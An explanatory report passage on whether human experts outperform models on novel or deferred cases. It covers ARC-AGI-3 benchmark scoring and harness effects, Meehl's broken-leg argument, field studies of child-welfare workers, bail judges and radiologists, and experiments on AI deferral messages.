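The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests in machine reasoning, went further and tried to make every problem new to everyone. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games, called environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen explains what the keys do or how to win.

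A player might press a key, see a coloured block move, find that it stops at certain cells and guess that it has to reach another block. The first level is easy and shows the basic idea, and later levels combine the rules learned so far with new ones. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The picture changes only after the player acts, so quick reflexes don't matter.

The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

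### What "humans solve 100%" means

To find out how hard the games were for people, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. Together they tried 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions, for a fee of $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and each had one attempt.

A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of the ten people completed every level. The foundation sent the other games back to their designers. Its statement that people can solve every environment therefore means that at least two in ten did. Many games had six or more solvers, but where only two people succeeded, handing the game to a randomly chosen person would fail eight times in ten.

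The scoring also leaves out the people who failed. For each level, the foundation ranks everyone who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the median person as the baseline. (With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the middle two.) If the baseline is *h* actions and the model uses *a*, the model's score for the level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

with a small bonus, up to a cap, for using fewer actions than the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, official runs stop once the model has used five times the baseline. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions.

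Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, level 1 counts for 1/15 of the score and level 5 for 5/15. Suppose a model completes the first three levels with twice the baseline number of actions and then gets stuck. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%. A model that completed all five levels at the same pace would still score only 25%.

The scores show how fast the models improved, but the gap between the model and human scores doesn't measure the human advantage. This is because a score of 25% doesn't mean that the model failed three times out of four, and the human score of 100% doesn't describe the average person.

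### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had an official score of 30.16%, which Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* repeats. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't give the test set-up.

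| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Minimal | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Minimal | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Minimal ("Standard") | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own memory features ("Provider Adapter") | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 97.72% |
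| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not given | 100.00% |

The two September scores come from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point difference reflects what the model can remember rather than progress. A long game produces more pictures and text than a model can take in at once, so a program has to limit what the model carries from one move to the next. In the Standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model has less to work out again.

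These memory features mattered more than how hard the model thought. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a similar effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard set-up. With both models on the Standard set-up, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

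The Standard score is fairer for ranking developers' models, but the decision to hand a case to a person depends on the set-up that the owner will actually run. The human testers remembered what they had worked out a minute earlier, so a model that keeps its reasoning is arguably the closer match to them. When it kept its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

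Extra software doesn't always help this much. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built a program to manage Claude Opus 4.6's record of the game. It raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. A team that tested only the first game would have thought the human lead was gone.

People also still outperform many models. In October and November, ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 in ARC Prize's public competition, where systems have nine hours without internet access. An owner who can't send data to an outside company might be limited to such a system, and would still have reason to ask a person.

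Price can be another reason to hand a game to a person. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at about $13 before bonuses. At these prices, handing a game over saves money even when the person is less likely to solve it. If a person solved 60% of the games and the model solved all of them, the model would be worth its higher price only when a failure costs more than about $800.

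### How long a measured lead lasts

Models also improved quickly on the foundation's previous test, ARC-AGI-2. It consists of static puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, and the foundation tried it on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable. In December 2025, ARC Prize put the best commercial model at 37.6%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%.

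Leads like these can disappear because models get better at handling new problems, or because the problems stop being new. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives evidence that the problems in the older tests had stopped being new. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the colours without being told the code, so its training data had evidently contained similar puzzles. According to the paper, developers can also generate and solve millions of imitations, which weakens a test even if its questions stay secret. The same could have happened to ARC-AGI-3 after March. The foundation made its private games unlike the public ones to make this harder, but that doesn't rule it out.

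If models score higher on these puzzles because they have become better at new problems in general, the human advantage should shrink on a hospital's unusual cases too. It may not shrink there at all if the models have mostly practised on similar puzzles. Puzzle scores can't show which explanation is right, so a hospital deciding whether to hand cases to experts has to measure the advantage on its own cases, and measure it again whenever it changes the model or the software around it.

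Repeating the measurement is cheaper than doing it the first time if the hospital keeps a private set of flagged cases with known answers and the experts' original judgements. It then only has to run the new model on them. But the set needs to be large. Suppose the expert and the model are equally accurate but exactly one of them is right on 30% of cases, as in the earlier example of 100 degraded pictures. Then 200 cases measure the human advantage to within about 8 points, which is too imprecise for a 5-point threshold. Getting within 3 points takes about 1,300 cases, or $26,000 of expert time at $20 per case. Different cases may also be unusual for the new model, so the hospital needs to add fresh ones from time to time.

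ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of how well experts handle new cases. Its human testers had no relevant training, and its designers tried to make sure that no such training could exist. A cardiologist reading a strange heart scan still knows a great deal about hearts, but the games don't test that kind of knowledge. The physicians who took mARC-QA had medical knowledge, but its questions hardly resemble their work.

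Mistakes in the games also have little consequence. A player can press a key just to see what happens, then undo the move or restart the level, and lose only a few actions. A doctor can't learn how a patient reacts to a drug this way. Because the games' rules never change and each level has a definite end, they reward quick experiments. They can't show whether people or models are better at holding back when an experiment could do harm.

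## Overriding a statistical prediction in exceptional cases

Psychologists debated when a person should overrule a formula long before novelty detectors existed. In their version, the person sees the formula's prediction and can reject it if the case seems exceptional. Like handing over novel cases, this assumes that people do better than the formula on unusual cases. The field evidence is mixed. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania often disregarded risk scores that a software fault had distorted, but about 90% of the bail judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm they were overruling.

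### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that whoever built the formula had no reason to include them.

The example assumes that the person knows something the formula doesn't and can tell real exceptions from apparent ones. A broken leg will obviously keep someone home for the evening, but a psychiatrist who notices that a patient seems unusually cheerful is much less sure what follows from it.

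Suppose a formula predicts that 1,000 people will go to the cinema, and 900 of them do. Of the 100 who stay at home, 20 have a broken leg.

| | Predictions overruled | Errors corrected | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Person who overrules it only for broken legs | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Person who also overrules it for 50 people who look tired | 70 | 25 | 45 | 120 |

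The person in the last row spots every broken leg and still does worse than the formula. With only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or adds one, so overrides reduce errors only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. Here it was wrong in 25 of 70, or 36%.

If a wrong override does harm *a* and a correct one prevents harm *b*, overriding does more good than harm only when the share of overruled predictions that were wrong exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). When *b* is nine times *a*, that threshold is 10%. Serious consequences aren't by themselves a reason to prefer a person's judgement, because whoever uses the statistical formula can account for them by moving its cut-off. CogSci Summaries does mention them as a reason to prefer a clinician's judgement, in its outline of *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* by Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989).

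A novelty detector would probably miss the broken leg because it scores only the inputs that the formula uses, and this man's age and habits are ordinary. Meehl's example therefore supports having someone check every case for decisive facts more than it supports handing over the cases with unusual inputs. Checking every case takes a lot of work.

### Too many exceptions

Some of Meehl's contemporaries doubted that group statistics could settle an individual case. Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. He has a point if someone knows more about that delinquent, as with the man's broken leg. Otherwise 80% is the best available estimate, and a clinician who departs from it needs a reason that helps predict whether the delinquent will reoffend.

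Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that a clinician could beat a formula by detecting a rare fact. But they concluded that people are more accurate overall when they rely on the formula alone, because "clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". In a meta-analysis of 136 studies, Grove and colleagues (2000) found clinicians substantially more accurate than formulas in only eight (about 6%). Formulas usually kept their advantage even when clinicians had extra information, such as impressions from an interview.

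Most of this evidence is indirect, because it compares clinicians with formulas across all cases. A clinician could do worse overall and still be right about the exceptional cases. An older study, described in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, comes closer to testing overrides. Fourteen graduate students working as counsellors predicted other students' grades. Eleven were less accurate than a formula, and three were more accurate, though not significantly so. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the formula, though this result was only borderline significant. With the formula, the weakest counsellors predicted as well as the best ones.

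### A fault in a child-welfare score

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied people who, unlike the counsellors, had particular reason to think a statistical prediction was wrong. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the removal score reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

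Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores on the workers' screens were wrong, usually by a little. The researchers later recalculated the scores and examined decisions on 11,802 reports:

- Workers investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.
- When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of reports whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.
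- They investigated reports that should have been marked as mandatory about equally often whatever score appeared, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Workers were better at catching risks the tool had missed than at dismissing its false alarms. They still investigated more than half of the reports it had flagged by mistake. Among reports below the highest scores, they investigated overrated ones about as often as correctly rated ones.

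The workers could do this because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the correct records themselves. They don't seem to have discovered the fault. The tool displayed only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had also displayed its inputs. But a convenient summary might have discouraged them from opening the original records.

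A novelty score would have helped little here, because a family whose history had been replaced with zeros would look like a family with no history. A program that compared the tool's inputs with the database could have caught the wrong zeros in every case, and running it would have taken almost no effort.

The study doesn't establish that workers were more accurate than the faulty tool, because the corrected score is also a prediction. Later outcomes offer some further support for the workers' decisions. Among the investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of the underrated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. But that outcome reflects another social worker's judgement, and nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the reports that weren't investigated. These workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived,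 and newer staff might rely on it more.

### Sixty-two bail judges

An algorithm that works as intended is harder to improve on. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges had to release most defendants before trial while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. They overruled the algorithm in 18% of all cases and in 54% of those where it recommended detention.

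It is difficult to tell whether they were right, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime in the city. Judges also differ in how many people they release, and a lenient judge may see more misconduct without being any worse at predicting it. The researchers dealt with both problems in three steps:

1. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants.
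2. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gave an estimate of misconduct if judges had released everyone below that score.
3. For each judge, they found the cut-off at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants, and compared the two misconduct rates.

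At equal release rates, the judges' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than a random choice of whom to release. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% figure in the 2025 journal version. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everybody.

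The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but this estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. The share fell to about 5% when judges were compared with a more sophisticated algorithm that the researchers built from the same inputs.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for similar defendants. Experience, politics and a law degree made no clear difference, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

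The better and weaker judges seem to differ mainly in how they used private information, meaning facts the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues trained one program to imitate the better judges' decisions and another to imitate the weaker judges', using only the algorithm's inputs. The two programs performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed the program that imitated them, so their extra information helped. The weaker judges did worse than their program, so they would have made fewer mistakes by applying their own habits mechanically.

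Weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release defendants for whom a court officer had noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on race.

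Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for a few shifts after a defendant in another case was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release. Usually another judge had released that defendant. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

The judges had little chance to learn from the hearings. They usually decided beforehand from a written report, and the hearing typically lasted less than five minutes and involved no questions to the defendant. Much of the information that the judges had and the algorithm lacked was in that report, so the algorithm's designers could add it to the formula. A judge who questioned defendants properly might have more to contribute.

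Even a small advantage can be worth paying for when errors are expensive. Judges in the better group lowered misconduct by about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers estimate that avoiding about 300 offences a year would save $2.8 million, or roughly $9,300 per offence, so this advantage is worth about $140 per released defendant. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points, which costs about $330 per released defendant.

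A court would therefore like to know which judges to trust. Judges' performance on earlier cases did correlate with their performance on later ones (0.64 after correcting for statistical noise). But the estimates for most judges were too imprecise to use, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. Few hospitals would have that many novel cases for each radiologist.

### Overrides that have little to do with the case

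Judges may also accept or reject a prediction because of how their decision will look. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding an explicit recommendation changed judges' bail decisions even though the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The defendants were no less risky, but the recommendation may have made leniency safer for judges, for instance by giving them something to cite if the decision went wrong.

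*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges' behavior returned to normal soon after the vote. A low override rate can therefore mean that judges are avoiding blame, even if they have useful information about the defendant.

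### A test for private information

An expert can be less accurate than a model and still know something it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this. Let *X* be the model's inputs, *Y* the true outcome and *Ŷ* the expert's prediction. If the expert adds nothing to the inputs, then

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

which means that, once *X* is known, the expert's prediction carries no further information about the outcome.

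To test this, the researchers pair cases with the same inputs and swap the expert's two decisions in a random half of the pairs. They count the errors and repeat the procedure many times. If the expert uses only *X*, the shuffled decisions should be about as good as the real ones. If the real decisions almost always produce fewer errors, the expert must be distinguishing between cases with the same inputs.

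Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and pulse.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Patients needing care who were admitted | Other patients sent home | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
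| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The score produced more correct decisions than the doctors did at all three cut-offs. A cut-off of 7 is the most accurate, but using it means sending home more than a quarter of the patients who need care, so a hospital would probably prefer one of the lower cut-offs.

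The doctors still passed the test easily. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. If the doctors had used only the nine inputs, those 44 pairs should have split about evenly. The score leaves out, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can find out by asking.

The doctors' extra information prevented only about 40 errors among 2,000 patients, or 2 per 100. Choosing at random within the 44 pairs would have got about 22 pairs wrong, with two errors in each, for a total of about 44 errors. The doctors made 4. The test also doesn't account for the possibility that admitting a patient changes the outcome.

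The test would be hard to run on novel cases, because they rarely have a close match. The researchers say it also doesn't suit data with very many inputs, which would rule out pairing images pixel by pixel. A hospital could instead pair flagged cases for which the model made the same prediction, and test whether its experts add anything to that prediction.

### Asking for the fact instead of handing over the decision

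If the doctor only adds one missing fact, handing over the whole decision wastes what the model does well. In a simple example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025), two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four answers is right. The model has one fact and the expert has the other, so each is right half the time. A rule that uses only the model's information to choose which of them decides cannot raise accuracy above 50%. If the expert gives the model the missing fact, accuracy rises to 100%.

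Real facts are seldom this decisive, but the same approach would work for the broken leg. Someone only has to ask the man whether anything will stop him from going out. In an emergency department, a nurse could ask every patient about blood thinners and enter the answer into a score revised to include it.

### When an override is informative

An override is most likely to be informative when the person has relevant information that the model lacks, as the physicians who examined skin patients before a biopsy did. A radiologist who sees only the image that the system flagged has no such advantage. The radiologist might still be better than the model at reading unusual images, but Meehl's argument gives no reason to expect that.

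A person can recognise a fault only from evidence the fault hasn't affected. The child-welfare workers had the caller's account and the original records. If they had seen the same false zeros that the tool received, they would have had much less reason to doubt its scores. A system that relies on people to catch its errors should therefore give them the original data as well as the score.

Feedback should help people learn which exceptions are real. None of these field studies tested this, but Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges about released defendants who later committed misconduct. That feedback alone might simply teach judges to detain more people, because they would never find out when someone they detained would have behaved. Emergency doctors can learn about both kinds of error, because a patient they wrongly send home may come back and one they wrongly admit turns out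 not to need treatment. For truly novel cases, even accurate feedback is scarce, since an expert may never see a similar case again.

Recording the reason for each override would make the feedback more useful. In the cinema example, the formula's owner would learn that it was wrong in all 20 cases where people overruled it for a broken leg, but in only 5 of the 50 where they overruled it because someone looked tired. The owner could then allow overrides for broken legs and forbid them for tiredness. Any reason that was reliable and common enough could become an input to the formula, leaving people to watch for exceptions too rare to appear in the records.

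## How people perform on the cases handed to them

An expert who beats a model in an experiment may do worse when handling cases that a model defers. In a reader study, experts see many abnormal cases, know that researchers will check their answers and usually have no model beside them. In one comparison, radiologists missed 30% of a set of breast cancers during ordinary work but only 12% of the same cancers in a test session. A gap that large could erase many of the human advantages measured so far.

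### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) warned in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that it could affect searches for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people's miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people who seldom find anything become less willing to report a target, give up sooner and look at fewer of the objects in each image. They also raise fewer false alarms.

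Some of these misses may be hasty responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their own mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer. A radiologist can also go back and change a report, so the laboratory effect might have disappeared in a hospital.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours.

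| | Ordinary work, about 1% cancers | Test session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Errors over the 100 cases | 25% | 19.5% |

In the test session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one found each of the other eight. The difference in total errors is 5.5 points, slightly more than the 5 points needed to break even at the costs used earlier. A model could therefore look worth replacing in the test session but not in the clinic, even with the same images and the same group of radiologists.

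The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. The radiologists knew the session was an experiment, and their answers had no effect on a patient's care. Evans and colleagues couldn't avoid this, because radiologists would have noticed if half their patients in the clinic had cancer. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so a lack of effort there is unlikely to explain the result.

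A simple calculation suggests that the radiologists weren't just more willing to say "cancer" in the test session. Signal detection theory separates that willingness from the ability to tell ill from healthy, which it measures as

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of cancers flagged, *F* is the share of healthy women flagged, and *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. *d*′ is about 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the test. If the radiologists had only become more willing to flag cases, they would have had to flag about 42% of healthy women to catch 88% of the cancers, but they flagged 27%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from other features of the test session. The numbers are small, though, and the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

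### More abnormal cases in the queue

Disease may be more common among deferred cases than in an expert's ordinary work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a novelty detector flags half of them and 5% of everyone else. The expert then receives 545 patients, of whom 50 are ill, or about 9%, which is nine times the usual rate. The expert should therefore miss a smaller share of the ill patients than in ordinary work and raise more false alarms. If the detector mainly flags images from a new scanner, disease will be no more common than usual among the deferred cases, and the expert's habits may not change.

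Whether such a change in habits is an improvement depends on *q*, the share of patients in the queue who are ill. Reading as in the test session rather than as in the clinic avoids 18*q* misses per 100 cases but adds 7(1 − *q*) false alarms, so it reduces total errors only when *q* is above 7/25, or 28%. When *q* is 9%, the change is still worthwhile if a miss is more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm, which is easy to believe for cancer.

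People may still miss a particular rare disease in a queue rich in abnormal cases, because a novelty detector is likely to collect many different oddities, each of them rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If a disease affects 1 patient in 10,000 and the queue makes it nine times as common, it will still appear in only 0.09% of cases, which is in the range where players did badly.

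Hospitals have few proven ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Wolfe and other researchers later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. It gave people occasional bursts of trials with frequent targets and told them whether they had been right. A deferral queue could supply the frequent targets, but feedback would be harder to give because the right answers for novel cases often arrive late or never.

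### Things nobody was looking for

The prevalence effect concerns targets people know to look for, but people can also overlook something obvious because their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into some of the slices. According to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, only four of the radiologists and none of the novices in the study noticed it.

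A gorilla has no medical meaning, so missing it did no harm and may reflect good concentration on nodules. But the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the subject in radiology, and some of the unexpected objects were clinically important, such as a large breast mass. It also notes that radiologists who have noticed one abnormality are less likely to notice others.

This is a particular problem when a system hands over cases because they are novel, since the unusual feature may have nothing to do with the question the expert usually answers. If a system flags a scan because of an odd shadow near the spine and then asks the radiologist whether there are nodules in the lung, the radiologist may answer correctly and never see the shadow. Marking the region that raised the novelty score might help, but it could also draw attention away from the rest of the scan. We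 can't tell from the gorilla experiment which effect would be stronger.

### Telling people that the model deferred

Designers often estimate how well a deferral system will work by combining a model's answers with judgements that people made earlier, without the model. This assumes that people judge a case the same way when they know a model has declined to answer it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Participants had to say whether each picture contained an animal, which might be a few specks on the horizon.

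The system deferred pictures when its score fell in an uncertain range, so the study tested deferral by uncertainty rather than by novelty. The researchers showed 80 deferred pictures to 198 people recruited online. They varied whether a message said that the model had deferred and whether it included the model's prediction. The two approximate figures follow from the published averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
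|---|---|---|
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% right | about 59% right |
| Not told | 58.4% right | about 56% right |

Telling people that the model had handed a picture over to them raised their accuracy by about 3 points, perhaps because they expected it to be difficult and looked harder. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti pictures also did better when they knew this.

The researchers chose the 80 pictures so that the model was right on exactly half, which makes the human lead look larger than it would be in use. The model was right on 57.7% of all the pictures the system deferred in its test data. Adjusting the human scores to that mix gives about 60% for people who weren't told and 63% for people who were. The human lead is then about 2 points without the message and 5 with it, so showing that one sentence on the screen could determine whether handing over reaches the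 break-even point.

Both scores are far below the 96% that individual volunteers achieved on a wider set of these photographs. On the pictures the model got wrong, people were right about half the time, no better than chance. This is close to version B of the earlier invented example, in which the person also fails on the cases the model gets wrong.

Among clinicians, a similar message seems to have done some harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them or none, and each disease had its own treatment. One group saw the system's predictions for all three diseases. For the other, the system replaced the predictions likely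 to do harm with "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong, a much higher share than could be expected of a real system.

| Decisions where the prediction was likely to be harmful | No AI | Prediction shown | Told that the model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
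| Needed treatments withheld | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. That fall was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. If the fall in accuracy is real, it could easily change a decision about deferral. Suppose a model is right on 54% of the decisions it would hand over. An experiment without AI would show clinicians to be 8 points more accurate than the model, but clinicians who knew the model had deferred would be only 1 point more accurate.

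Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read "defers" as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming they understood that it didn't mean this. The diseases with visible predictions may also have come to mind more easily. That could explain the difference from the camera study, where participants answered only one question about each picture and had no other predictions for comparison. It may be safer to hide every prediction for a patient once the system defers on one disease, but neither experiment tested this with clinicians.

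Experience with such tools may reduce the harm. Among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, the rate of withheld treatments was 2 points above the level without AI, compared with 13 points for the others. But the experienced group also included more physicians, men and older people, so experience may not be the cause. Everyone also judged three cases without AI before judging six with it, so loss of interest could explain some of the drop.

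### People, models and teams on unfamiliar cases

Unlike those two experiments, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* deliberately included unfamiliar cases, so it could test the idea that people might cope with a change in the data better than models. Its models for predicting defendants' behaviour were trained on records of people aged about 25 and over, then tested on younger defendants. Another model, for guessing people's professions, was trained on longer biographies and tested on short ones. Participants recruited online each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar examples. The table shows results for participants who had no AI help.

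| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | Human advantage | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

People's performance fell less than the model's on novel inputs in all three tasks, but they didn't gain enough in any of them to justify handing cases over. In the defendant task, people's performance still fell by about 5 points. The young defendants were new only to the model, so people may have done worse because young defendants' behaviour is harder to predict from a short list of facts.

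The age and length limits favoured people, because the researchers chose the ones that hurt the models most. But the participants were not judges or recruiters, which worked against them. The models were simple, adding up the weights of separate facts or words, and a stronger model's performance might have dropped less or more.

People who were given the AI's predictions and explanations didn't reliably beat the AI alone. On unfamiliar defendants, some human-AI teams did slightly better than the AI, but none of the differences was statistically significant. People were better at rejecting wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants than about familiar ones, most clearly in the task about release before trial, but they showed no such improvement with biographies. Letting people change the facts and see how the prediction changed made the AI seem more useful in the two tasks about defendants,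 but it didn't make anyone's decisions more accurate.

### When the model's guess comes with the case

A system can hand over a case and still show its best guess, which may be exactly what the doctor needs when the disease is rare. In *AI의 희귀 질환 진단…최상의 판단 지점은 어디*, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) describes a test at Asan Medical Center in Seoul on a cancer that makes up less than 0.4% of all kidney cancers. The World Health Organization first listed it in 2016, so most pathologists never learned about it in training. It looks like other kidney cancers under the microscope, and doctors won't order the further tests needed to confirm it unless they suspect it. They had suspected it from the start in only 36% of 39 patients with the disease.

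Twenty-one specialists and trainees judged 30 difficult tissue samples with and without an AI built to recognise one type of cancer. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 60.0% to 73.3%, or four more correct answers in 30, and they did not take significantly longer. The article gives no score for the AI alone on these samples, so it doesn't show whether the people or the AI should have decided them.

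The doctors fell into two groups. Those inclined to accept the AI's advice improved most, but they agreed with it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The more cautious doctors agreed with wrong advice 60% of the time and gained less from good advice. Some of that agreement would have occurred anyway, because a doctor can make the same mistake unaided. Neither clinical experience nor speciality predicted which group a doctor belonged to, so a hospital can't avoid the problem by sending these cases to its most senior pathologists.

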